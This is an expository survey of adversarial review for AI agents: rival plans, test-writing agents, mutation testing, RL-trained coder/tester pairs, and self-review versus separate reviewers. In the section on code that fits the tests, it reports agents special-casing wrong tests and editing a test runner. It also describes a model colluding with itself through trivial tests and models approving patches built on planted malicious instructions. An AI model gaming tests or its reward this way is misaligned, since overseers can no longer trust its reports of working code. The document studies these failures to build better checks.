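A synthesiser may also try to please both sides. For the database, it might choose a closure halfway between the two plans and shut the shop for 90 minutes, leaving the copy half finished.

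Abdali and colleagues' published examples show a similar drift when the model develops ideas instead of solving problems. One begins with the Keynesian advice that governments should spend more and cut taxes in a recession, and do the opposite in a boom. In each round, the model finds something missing and adds it in the synthesis. After four rounds, the idea no longer includes advice on what a government should do in a recession, only the claim that intervention can help but "must be balanced with" long-term effects, efficiency, governance and global factors.

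The instructions encourage this because they call for a third view that unifies the first two, with no option to reject either. A panel of models then votes on whether the synthesis followed the instructions and whether it added something new. The panel voted that the economics example followed the instructions but added nothing new. It does not vote on whether the idea has become too vague to use.

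Frontier Autolab's boards had to choose, but they could avoid a difficult choice by keeping a promising idea as a side project. In the run with the fullest records, models made the decision in five of the six historical periods. In four of those five, a department identified the technology that the judge later called decisive, but the board chose something closer to the existing business. In 1996, for example, the company built an exchange for business documents and kept search ranking based on users' clicks as a research project, which it dropped in 1998. The run is weak evidence about real foresight, because the models already knew how history turned out and the same model played the company and the judge. But it shows that a good rival proposal can reach the synthesiser and still have little effect.

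A pipeline can make vague compromise harder by requiring a verdict on each assumption, along with the fact that supports the verdict and the condition that would reverse it. It should also let the synthesiser adopt either plan unchanged. Combining the plans is reasonable when different assumptions fail in each, as in the database example. The pipeline can then end by checking whether the combined plan still works, which would rule out the 90-minute closure.

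A judge that picks one plan, as RocqStar's does, avoids blending the rival plans, but it may then accept all of the winning plan's assumptions. Cosier and Schwenk suspected that people do this.

### A counterplan or more criticism

A counterplan takes more work than a critique, so it should improve the result more than spending the same effort on further criticism would. Experiments on people have had conflicting results about which method is better. For models, the closest comparison is between Abdali and colleagues' method and Self-Refine, which uses self-criticism but no opposing solution.

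Across five models and four sets of questions, the dialectical method scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons, tied in 3 and scored lower in 2. It led by an average of 1.8 percentage points. The lead was clearest on GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics problems generated from templates, where all five models gained between 1.0 and 6.1 points.

The published scores use whichever of the two temperature settings did better on each test, which favours the new method. With the worse setting on each test, the method still wins 13 comparisons, ties 1 and loses 6, with an average lead of 1.4 points, so choosing the better setting does not explain the result.

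Any advantage of the dialectical method over Self-Refine might come from more computing. Each dialectical round needs one call for the opposed solution and another for the synthesis, and the researchers do not show that Self-Refine used as many tokens. The two methods also used different instructions, so the rival solution would not necessarily be the cause.

Criticism alone can use many tokens. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) compares several agents with ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. Agents that criticised or deliberated at most steps used between 3 and more than 10 times as many tokens as ReAct, for modest gains. An agent that called for criticism only when needed succeeded more often than ReAct on all three benchmarks and used about as many tokens as ReAct on two of them. A counterplan should therefore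 have to outperform occasional criticism as well as constant criticism.

A critic can still dominate even with rival strategies. In one of Ghosh's four runs, the Red Team set numerical conditions for stopping every project, and the board adopted them each time. The company ran small manual trials for fifty simulated years and never built a product. It still received the highest average score in the historical periods, because the scoring rewarded caution. Every run was meant to include both rival proposals and a critic, so the study cannot separate their effects.

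No experiment published in 2026 seems to compare a counterplan with criticism alone using the same amount of computation. The existing tests mostly use questions with one right answer, where a counterplan is least useful. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes adversarial agents as largely unstudied in design work, where problems have no single correct solution.

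Researchers could compare the methods fairly by simulating migrations. They could give three groups of agents the same facts and the same number of tokens. One group would use the tokens for a longer first plan, another for a critique, and the third for a counterplan and a synthesis. Sunday orders would stay low in half the simulations and rise sharply before the move in the other half. The simulator could then add up the lost orders and engineering costs of each final plan. A useful counterplan would reduce losses when orders rose, without leading the agents to spend $24,000 when orders stayed low.

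## Agents that write tests to break code

Somebody has to judge whether a written objection is true. If the objection is that code gives a wrong answer, an agent can often turn it into a test, which runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the output the specification requires. If the reviewer invented the defect, the test usually passes and the objection can be dismissed, as the OpenSSL claim was after an agent tested it.

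A failing test shows only that the code's behavior doesn't match the test. The code is at fault only if the input is valid and the specification requires the expected output.

### A boundary bug, step by step

Suppose a shop ships orders of $50 or more free and charges $5 for smaller ones. Order totals are whole dollars and never negative. An author writes:

```python
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
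        return 0
    return 5
```

An order of exactly $50 should ship free, but this function charges $5. A test-writing agent can expose the bug as follows:

1. *Propose an input.* The function changes its behaviour around 50, so the agent tries 49, 50 and 51.
2. *Establish the right output.* By the shop's rule, the charges should be 5, 0 and 0. The agent must not take these values from the function itself, because it would copy the bug into the test.
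3. *Run the code.* The function returns 5, 5 and 0, so the test for 50 fails.
4. *Report the failure.* The author receives the input, the expected and actual outputs, and the rule that the code breaks.
5. *Repair the code.* The author changes `>` to `>=`.
6. *Repeat.* The software reruns every test, in case the repair broke something else, and the agent looks for another input that fails. The loop stops after a set number of rounds or when new tests stop failing.

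Working out the correct output is much harder for a large program than for a shipping charge. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem for programming competitions by having their agent write only the inputs and using a trusted reference solution to compute the outputs. An attack succeeds only if the input obeys the problem's limits, the reference solution handles it correctly and the target program fails on it.

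Before attacking any contestant's program, the agent tests the two programs that will judge the result. It sends illegal inputs and unusual legal ones to the input checker, and wrong outputs and unusual correct ones to the answer grader. Expert programmers examined 600 of the resulting attacks and found them all valid. However, most software has no reference solution, so a test writer has to work out the correct output from the requirements.

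A failing test also may not show the author what to change. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) compared feedback made up of a verdict and a written diagnosis with the same feedback plus a program that generates a counterexample. The version without the generator scored higher in nine of twelve settings, though this was a limited test of the generator's value because many reviews had none to add. A verdict with a diagnosis also scored higher than a verdict with a generator in ten of the twelve, so an agent that finds a failing input should explain the cause too.

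### Tests that reject correct code

Running a test exposes an invented defect only if the test itself is sound. These tests would all fail on a correct shipping function:

| Fault in the test | Example | Why the test is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expected output | `shipping(60)` must return 5 | Orders of $50 or more ship free |
| Invalid input | `shipping(-10)` must raise an error | Totals are never negative |
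| Unrequired behaviour | `shipping(20)` must write to a log | Nobody asked for a log |

Someone has to compare such a test with the specification before dismissing it, but the dispute is narrower than one over a vague written complaint because everyone can see exactly what behavior the test requires.

In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often tests written by coding agents make this kind of mistake. They collected 82,579 patches that agents had written for 619 software issues, and used each project's official tests to classify them as correct or incorrect. They then had 12 combinations of model and coding agent write tests for the issues, and ran those tests on the patches. The table shows four of the 12 combinations. The last column is the share of issues for which the tests failed on the original bug, passed on the reference fix and classified every patch correctly.

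| Test writer | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Issues with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught the most wrong patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. If every correct patch the tests didn't accept counts as a false alarm, sensitivity (d′) is about 1.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 1.5 for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore caught more wrong patches because its tests were stricter, not because they were better at telling wrong patches from correct ones. Lu and colleagues had removed issues that most test writers found easy to reproduce, so these rates probably understate how well the models do on ordinary work.

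In one issue, the Caddy web server failed to start when a setting listed several default addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test looked sound because it failed on the buggy server and passed on the reference fix. But it also required an error if the setting was empty, which the issue did not specify, so it rejected a correct patch. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test did not, so it accepted a patch labelled incorrect. The issue did not specify the order, so the official tests may have been too strict.

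A team can catch some bad tests by running them on several solutions it already trusts. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), adding generated tests to one programming problem cut the share of wrong solutions that passed from 53 to 5 percent, and all 192 correct solutions still passed. On another problem, the added tests cut that share from 41 to 3 percent, but they also cut the share of correct solutions that passed from 100 to 25 percent. On other problems, some faulty tests required correct code to handle inputs outside the specification.

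### Mutation testing

Tests can also be too weak to catch a bug. If the shop tested its function only on orders of $20 and $80, the tests would pass with or without the boundary bug, even though their *coverage*, the share of lines they run, would be 100 percent.

Mutation testing measures what the tests can detect. A tool makes copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small deliberate defect, and runs the tests on every copy. A mutant is *killed* if at least one test fails on it and *survives* if every test passes.

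| Change to the repaired function | Tests of $20 and $80 | With a test of $50 added |
|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | Survives | Killed |
| `50` becomes `51` | Survives | Killed |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | Killed | Killed |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | Killed | Killed |

To kill a surviving mutant, a test writer must find an input for which the mutant and the original behave differently. Sometimes no such input exists. In a function that returns the larger of two numbers, changing `>=` to `>` makes no difference, because when the numbers are equal, returning either one gives the same result. Requiring an agent to kill every mutant could therefore have the same effect as an issue quota, since the only way to meet the target might be to write an unfair test.

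Simple rules can generate mutants, but a language model can also write them. In *Adversarial Iterative Unit Test Generation with Large Language Models*, one model plants subtle bugs that the existing tests miss, and another improves the tests until they catch the bugs.

### A pre-registered study of test-hardening

In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) tested whether a critic that knows which mutants survived can strengthen a set of tests. He fixed the hypotheses, programs and success criteria before paying for any runs.

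Claude Sonnet 5 first wrote tests for a Python module. A critic then received a list of the surviving mutants and wrote tests to kill them. This continued for up to four rounds, stopping early if two rounds in a row killed no new mutants. A new test counted only if it passed twice on the original module. The critic was either Claude Sonnet 5 again or GPT-5.6 Terra, a similarly priced model from a different company.

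The first experiment used five modules, and the table gives the number of mutants killed in four of them. For graph-guard and rag-guard, which kept their existing tests, Otterson counted only the mutants that those tests had missed. He removed the existing tests from packaging and idna, so every mutant counted.

| Module | Mutants | Claude's first tests only | With Claude as critic | With GPT as critic |
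|---|---|---|---|---|
| graph-guard | 22 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| rag-guard | 25 | 21 | 25 | 25 |
| packaging | 69 | 36 | 68 | 68 |
| idna | 187 | 123 | 187 | 187 |
| Total | 303 | 192 | 297 | 302 |

With Claude as critic, the loop killed every mutant that a single attempt had killed, plus 105 more. The comparison excludes the fifth module because its runs with Claude as critic kept failing for technical reasons.

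Otterson had also predicted that a critic from another model family would do better. GPT killed five more mutants than Claude, all in one module, which gave a p-value of 0.0625. He had set a threshold of 0.05 in advance, so he reported a null result. The critics disagreed on only five mutants, and five coin tosses all land the same way one time in sixteen, or 0.0625, so no outcome could have met the threshold. In the other three modules, both critics killed nearly every mutant, which left almost no room for a difference.

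In an earlier version of the analysis, the software limited Claude's replies to 16,000 tokens without checking whether they reached the limit, and set no such limit for GPT. Claude wrote much longer replies than GPT, so the software cut some of them off, rejected the incomplete files and recorded no kills for them. In that version, GPT killed 217 mutants that Claude missed (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶).

On the packaging module, this happened to both of Claude's rounds as critic. When Otterson raised the limit and repeated the run, Claude killed 32 more mutants and matched GPT. The other 185 mutants came from the module that dropped out. No automatic check had detected the problem. An adversarial reviewer of the finished analysis found it by asking why those rounds kept failing.

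A different model then reviewed the draft paper and found a flaw in the design. Each version of the process had started with its own newly written tests, so luck in those first tests could have affected the comparison. Otterson ran a second experiment in which every version continued from the same saved tests. He used the four modules in the table, with five sets of starting tests for each. For the packaging module, the five starting sets killed between 29 and 45 of the 69 mutants, so the concern was justified.

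With Claude as critic, the loop killed an average of 78 percent of the mutants that the starting tests had missed (uncertainty interval 59 to 94 percent). The averages ranged from 50 percent for graph-guard to 99 percent for idna. GPT's average was 18 percentage points higher than Claude's (interval 4 to 35 points). GPT's runs cost $2.01 in total, and Claude's cost $11.14.

Otterson treats the comparison between critics as a pilot. More than half of GPT's lead in kills came from one run in which Claude killed no mutants. In that run, one of Claude's replies broke a formatting rule and another hit the new 32,000-token limit. Without that run, the lead falls to 13 points. There are still signs of a real difference on graph-guard, where Claude stopped after killing 5 of the 10 remaining mutants in every run, while GPT killed all 10 in four of five runs. But the experiment covered only four modules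 and one model from each company, so it cannot show that changing model families helps in general.

The evidence for the loop itself is stronger, because the second experiment removed the effect of a lucky or unlucky first draft. It still doesn't show how much the list of surviving mutants helped, because Otterson did not give the test writer the same number of extra rounds without the list. The mutants were also simple artificial defects, and Mahmud's hardware reviewers found such defects easier to catch than real bugs.

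The loop also cannot find a bug that is already in the code, because the software discarded any new test that failed on the original module. It discarded 19 tests for this reason in the first experiment, and Otterson treats them as tests with wrong expected outputs. Test-hardening therefore protects working code against later mistakes.

### Finding inputs that break wrong solutions

An agent trying to find an existing bug has to look for a failing input without a list of known defects. Sinha and colleagues tested this in 2025 with REFUTE, a benchmark that gives a model a programming problem and an incorrect solution. The model must write a valid input for which that solution gives a wrong answer, and software checks the input by running both the incorrect solution and a correct one on it.

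In one problem, the goal is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. The incorrect program always takes the item with the highest value per kilogram. A counterexample has a limit of 9 kg, one item that weighs 7 kg and is worth $8, and three items that each weigh 3 kg and are worth $3. The program takes the $8 item and has no room for another, but the three smaller items fit exactly and are worth $9 together.

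According to *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), the models in REFUTE could solve around 48 percent of the problems but found counterexamples for fewer than 9 percent of the wrong solutions. Being able to write a correct program therefore did not guarantee that a model could find a counterexample to an incorrect one.

These figures describe models from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a REFUTE score for a 2026 model. Related tests suggest models can do much better when the bugs are easier. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, to find counterexamples for basic Python exercises with one planted bug each. When it correctly called a program buggy, 73.5 percent of its counterexamples were valid. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests also rejected most of the wrong patches in SWEPatchTest, though they may have rejected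 some for invalid reasons.

### InfCode's paired agents

A test writer can also challenge a patch while the patch writer is still working on it. In *InfCode* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one agent writes tests that reproduce a reported bug and another writes a patch that passes them. The test writer then looks for cases its tests missed and adds stronger tests, and the patch writer revises the code. The exchange ends when the patch passes the stronger tests without a change, or after a fixed number of rounds. A selector then compares the candidate patches, running them if necessary, and picks one.

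Li and colleagues removed parts of this system in an experiment on 300 issues from SWE-bench Lite, using the model DeepSeek-V3.

| Version | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 121 (40.3%) |
| Without the adversarial rounds | 109 (36.3%) |
| Without the selector | 97 (32.3%) |

The text gives 118 for the full system instead of the table's 121. Either way, the adversarial rounds helped solve at most about a dozen more issues, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing the selector reduced the number solved by twice as much, so part of the system's success came from writing several patches and choosing well among them. The scores don't show how often the test writer wrote a test that required incorrect behavior and made the patch worse.

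With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, InfCode resolved 397 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. This put it first on the leaderboard in November 2025, three issues ahead of the next system. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used adversarial methods to strengthen the tests for 50.2 percent of the benchmark's issues and found that the original tests had inflated success rates by accepting some wrong patches.

*SwingArena* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) evaluates models with a similar pairing. One model submits a patch, another writes tests for it, and the project's automatic build and test system determines the result.

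### Training code writers and test writers together

InfCode gives existing models opposed jobs. Other researchers train models for these jobs with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Code-A1* (2026), one model is rewarded more for passing tests and another for exposing defects. As the code improves, the test writer has to find harder cases. *RM -RF* (2026) describes an earlier system, UTRL, that trains two models against each other in the same way.

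*Code-A1* uses separate models to write code and tests because a single model doing both can collude with itself. If the model sees its code while writing the tests, it can write trivial tests and collect an easy reward for passing them. If it cannot see the code, its tests tend to be generic and miss bugs specific to that program. *ACE* (2026) uses a single model for both roles but has it propose only test inputs, so it cannot write a wrong expected output.

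Rewarding a test writer for each failure can also encourage wrong tests. Every sensible program would fail a test that requires `shipping(20)` to return 7, so that test would get the maximum reward. Rewarding the test writer only when correct programs pass can encourage weak tests, such as one that merely checks that `shipping(20)` returns a number.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CURE, which uses a reward that discourages both. In simplified notation:

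reward = v × (1 − a) − (1 − v) × b

Here *v* is the chance that the test is valid, *a* is the chance that a wrong program passes if the test is valid, and *b* is the same chance if the test is invalid. A valid test that rejects 60 percent of wrong programs earns 0.6. A trivial test that every program passes earns 0, and so does an invalid test that every program fails. An invalid test that every wrong program passes earns −1. To estimate these values, CURE uses existing trusted tests to classify programs as correct or wrong.

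*Code-A1* also rewards a balance of validity and difficulty. Lu and colleagues applied the same idea when choosing examples for a model to imitate. The share of wrong patches rejected rose from 59 to 64 percent, and the share of correct patches accepted rose from 44 to 50 percent, when they chose examples that accepted correct patches and rejected wrong ones instead of checking examples only against the reference fix. This suggests that the tests got better at telling correct patches from wrong ones rather than just stricter, although the researchers did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

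Rewarding bug reports only when they are proven can still make a reviewer too suspicious. Bottman and Oblomkov gave models a reward of *b* for calling a program correct, without checking the claim, and a larger reward of *r* for a counterexample that worked. If a model's counterexamples work with probability *p*, reporting a bug in a buggy program earns *p* × *r* on average. When *p* is 73.5 percent, *r* must be at least 1.36 times *b* for reporting the bug to earn as much as calling the program correct.

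When *r* was too low, training could teach models to call buggy programs correct. When the average reward for reporting a bug was three times that for calling the program correct, two small code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. They got no reward for this, since a correct program has no counterexample. Bottman and Oblomkov explain that training on buggy programs also makes the model more likely to call correct ones buggy. At a ratio of two, the models accepted about as many correct programs as before training. Running the counterexamples would still expose the false bug reports, but a team that read only the verdicts would have a much worse reviewer.

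### Code that fits the tests

An author can also make a test pass without making the code correct. Suppose the test writer wrongly requires `shipping(60)` to return 5. The author could add a special case for 60, and the shop would then charge those customers for shipping that should be free.

*EvilGenie* (2025) found this behaviour in a test of coding agents. GPT-5 wrote special logic to satisfy incorrect test cases. Gemini edited the file that ran the tests and removed its time limit, although its final program was correct and also worked with the original file. The agent that writes the code should therefore be able to dispute a test but not edit it.

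*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes FALCON, which uses one component to look for security flaws and records of the running program to decide whether each attack worked. This makes it harder for misleading evidence from the attacking component to pass as proof. The paper warns that reusing prepared attacks during training may teach a model to resist only those attacks, and proposes replacing them periodically.

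Teams can also hide some tests from the code's author so that the author can't write special cases for them. They should first run the hidden tests on several trusted solutions, because the author can't dispute an invalid test they can't see.

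## Self-critique by the author and attack by a separate agent

When no test can settle whether work is sound, a team has to rely on a reviewer's judgement. "The model checked its own work" may mean that it reviewed the work in the same conversation or that a new session of the same model did. A team can also use another model, from the same family or a different one. These arrangements differ in what the reviewer shares with the author.

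| Reviewer | What the change removes | What the reviewer still shares with the author |
|---|---|---|
| The author, in the same session | Nothing | The conversation, the author's position and all its training |
| The same model in a fresh context | The conversation and the author's position | All its training |
| Another model of the same family | Also some of the shared training | Much of its training data and methods |
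| A model of another family | Also one developer's particular data and methods | Any errors common to both developers' models |

A model is in the author's position when the answer it reviews appears in the conversation as its own earlier message. It has no reputation to protect, but seeing the answer there may still make it more likely to approve, and this possible bias is the closest it comes to having a stake in the answer.

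Using a separate agent usually changes other things too. A fresh reviewer may not know what the user asked for, and a different model may be better or worse at the task. Separation also doesn't guarantee a better result. In Qiu and Gill's programming test, neither self-critique nor one separate reviewer led to more problems being solved than no review.

### Self-correction before and after reasoning models

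*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, such as the result of running code. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that challenging a model's answer lowered its accuracy. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier work in which a model successfully corrected itself on general tasks using only feedback from a prompted model. Self-correction worked when reliable outside feedback was available or when developers had trained the model for it on a large scale. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* reported that models could correct a reasoning error once someone told them where it was, so the main difficulty seemed to be finding the mistake.

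Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, now do much of this checking unprompted. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 percent of answers from Qwen3 and 73 percent from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1 to 2 percent from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Asking a model to check its answer helps less when it has already done so.

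Self-critique often leaves the answer unchanged. In *First Try Matters* (2025), more than 90 percent of reasoning models' reflections confirmed the answer the model already had. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

More recent results are mixed. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that self-correction improved performance, most consistently on tasks with easily verified answers, though stronger models sometimes gained little. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models revise their answers without new evidence. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

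A model can improve overall while still spoiling many of its correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 percentage points on the mathematics problems but abandoned 19 percent of the answers it had got right. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which started at 92.5 percent, corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers and spoiled 31 of its 1,220 right ones. Its accuracy fell slightly because it had far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. A token limit cut short many of Phi's reasoning traces, so it might do better with a higher limit.

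The 2023 finding is therefore out of date as a general rule. Developers can also train models directly to check their own solutions, and *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that this made even small models much more accurate at it.

### Errors that a model misses in its own messages

A model may know enough to correct an error and still leave it in its own answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's unfinished reply. In one example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when the user made it, but ended its reply without a correction when the claim was in its own text.

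Tsui calculated a "blind spot" from how often models reached the right answer in each case:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80 percent of the user's errors but only 20 percent of its own, its blind spot is 75 percent, because its recovery rate is 75 percent lower for its own errors. The average blind spot was 64.5 percent across 14 open models without a reasoning mode, but it was small or negative in reasoning models. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Ordinary training examples rarely contain words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models contain many. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76 percent.

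The test exaggerates what a fresh context would achieve in practice. Tsui planted the errors, so many were ones the models could easily recognise. When he took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, because the model responds to the user's error in a new turn but can only continue the same reply when the error is its own.

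Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, come closer to an actual review. They asked ten models to rate work, including code patches, either in a fresh context or straight after the message containing it. When models rated their own patches in a fresh context, a patch that passed its tests had a 99 percent chance of being rated higher than one that failed. That chance fell to 92 percent when the rating came in the message after the patch, and to 89 percent when the patch and rating were in the same reply.

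The ratings rose mainly for incorrect patches, the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. In one security test, models were five times as likely to approve a patch based on planted malicious instructions. Telling a model that it had written the work had little effect by itself, so hiding the author's name would probably not help much. The work's position in the conversation mattered more, especially when the model had actually written it.

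Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently remove this bias. Tsui's result for reasoning models is more encouraging, but it concerns noticing mistakes while still writing. A model could do that well and still overrate the finished patch.

### Song's comparison of fresh and same-session review

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a fresh context also helps a model find specific errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Song had five errors planted in each, such as a calendar function that treated Saturdays as business days. Claude then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions.

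| Review by Claude | Planted errors found per piece | Other findings per piece | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context, work only | 1.4 | 3.1 | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 1.4 | 4.2 | 27.1% |
| Fresh context, work and original request | 1.1 | 3.2 | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 1.1 | 4.4 | 21.7% |

The fresh review did significantly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single same-session review (p = 0.26). It found about as many planted errors as the single review and reported fewer other findings. Some of those other findings may have been real defects.

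An earlier version of the paper claimed a clear win over the single review. While auditing the data, Song found that most of the findings in one same-session run also appeared in the script that wrote the results files. Song could not confirm that these findings were the model's own words and excluded the run. The earlier tests had also used just the first of the three runs, the only one in which the fresh review ranked first.

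A difference in language also complicates the result that held up. The fresh reviewer wrote in English and the same-session reviewer in Korean, and the program that scored the findings compared them with Korean descriptions. English might have helped Claude reason, or it might have kept the fresh reviews from getting credit for errors they found.

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) tested whether a fresh reviewer improves with another round, this time mostly in Korean. After the first review, the reviewer wrote questions, a separate session answered them on the author's behalf, and another fresh reviewer read the answers and looked for new errors. With the extra round, reviewers found more planted errors (3.03 per piece, up from 2.64) but also reported more false ones (8.5, up from 5.2), so F1 fell from 37.6 to 30.3 percent. These scores are higher than in the first experiment because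 Song had improved the scoring program.

Some reviewers also began to criticise the answers instead of the work. Song told them not to, but this barely reduced the false findings.

Pooling the findings of two fresh reviews gave an even lower score, 26.3 percent. Part of the drop came from counting repeated findings against precision, which is unfair to a team that merges duplicates. Even without the duplicates, the two reviews together found 3.1 planted errors and raised 9.7 false findings, and a smaller share of their findings matched a planted error than in a single review.

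The best score, 39.3 percent, came from keeping only the findings that appeared in at least two of three separate reviews. The lead over a single review is small, and Song reports no test of the difference. A team that runs several reviews should therefore filter the findings instead of keeping them all.

### Another model as the reviewer

A fresh context doesn't change the model's training. In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had three models from other developers review the same 30 pieces. The overlap between two reviews is the number of planted errors that both found divided by the number that either found. Two fresh Claude reviews overlapped by 52 percent on average. A fresh and a same-session Claude review overlapped by 60 percent, so changing the conversation did not obviously change which errors Claude found. A fresh Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review overlapped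 by 46 percent.

GPT-5.4 scored 32.1 percent when it saw only the work, as the fresh Claude reviewer did, which is not significantly better than Claude's 28.6 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 27.0 percent. A model was therefore not a better reviewer just because it was different from the author. In Otterson's main comparison of test writers, a critic from another model family also had no significant advantage.

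Combining models looked more promising, though much of the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 finding more errors than Claude, not from the two models having different weaknesses. In the first run, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, and the mixed pair found 82 on the same pieces, a difference that chance could explain.

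The kind of work may also matter. Claude did better than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7 against 29.8 percent) but worse on tutorials (24.5 against 40.7 percent), though Song did not test these differences for significance. About 9 percent of the false findings by reviewers from other developers seemed to come from gaps in the reviewers' own knowledge, and most of these findings claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist.

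Lu, Teehan and colleagues provide broader evidence, and the only direct evidence here about models of the same family. They studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems. Each solver wrote answers, and a verifier saw the problem and an answer and judged whether it was correct. This makes even their self-verification a fresh-context review. They measured:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

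If a solver is right 60 percent of the time and 75 percent of the answers that the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. A team could get close to this gain by asking the solver for new answers until the verifier accepts one.

Verification helped least when models checked their own answers, slightly more when they checked answers from models in the same family, and most when they checked answers from other families. It also helped less when the solver's and verifier's answers were more alike, which is consistent with the two models sharing errors. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

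Bias may not explain all of this pattern, because strong models would be at a disadvantage when verifying themselves even without it. A solver that is right 95 percent of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points, however good the verifier is. Its few wrong answers are also likely to be on hard problems, where any verifier would struggle.

### More errors detected, fewer answers repaired

Finding errors is useful only if the author then produces better work. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked the result of each objection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers. Every reviewer received the same initial solutions, accepted or rejected each one, and wrote a critique. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini read the critique and revised the solution once.

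| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (the author's model) | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b (another family) | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (weak, another family) | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

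Gemini detected the most errors in its own work, but its six-point gain could be due to chance. The reviewer from another model family missed 21 wrong answers but produced the largest gain, which was statistically significant.

In two cases, how well a reviewer detected errors did not match how useful its reviews were. Gemini objected much more readily than gpt-oss-20b, so its high recall came with many false alarms. By the usual formulas, Gemini's sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5 and its threshold for objecting (c) was about −0.3, compared with about 2.2 and 1.0 for gpt-oss-20b. gpt-oss-20b was therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones and less ready to object.

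The author also often failed to correct answers that the critic had rightly rejected. Of the 41 wrong answers that Gemini rejected, the author corrected 9, changed 23 to another wrong answer and left 9 unchanged. With gpt-oss-20b's critiques, the author corrected 12 of 27.

Gemini's false alarms did little damage because the author kept its answer after 15 of the 18. It changed the other three to wrong answers. In one case, the reviewer misused a fact about circles and persuaded the author to change the correct answer, 17, to 7. If the author had changed all 18 to wrong answers, its final accuracy would have been 43 percent, lower than without a reviewer.

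This doesn't necessarily contradict Khullar and colleagues, who found that models judged their own work too generously. Tanveer's reviewer ran in a separate call with a fresh context and saw only the problem and the last 2,000 characters of the solution, so the test is weak evidence of what Gemini would have done in the original session. The missing earlier steps may also have made some correct solutions look unfounded.

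The difference in final accuracy between the two main reviewers could be due to chance (p = 0.238). The evidence that gpt-oss-20b has a much lower false-alarm rate is stronger, but the study cannot separate the effect of its model family from that of its mathematical ability. A provider's limit also cut off 16 percent of its reviews, which Tanveer counted as acceptances. He describes gpt-oss-20b as the cheaper reviewer, but a problem took 3,511 tokens in total when gpt-oss-20b reviewed it, compared with 2,207 for self-review. Both used about the same number of tokens per additional correct answer.

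### Whether an attacking instruction can replace separation

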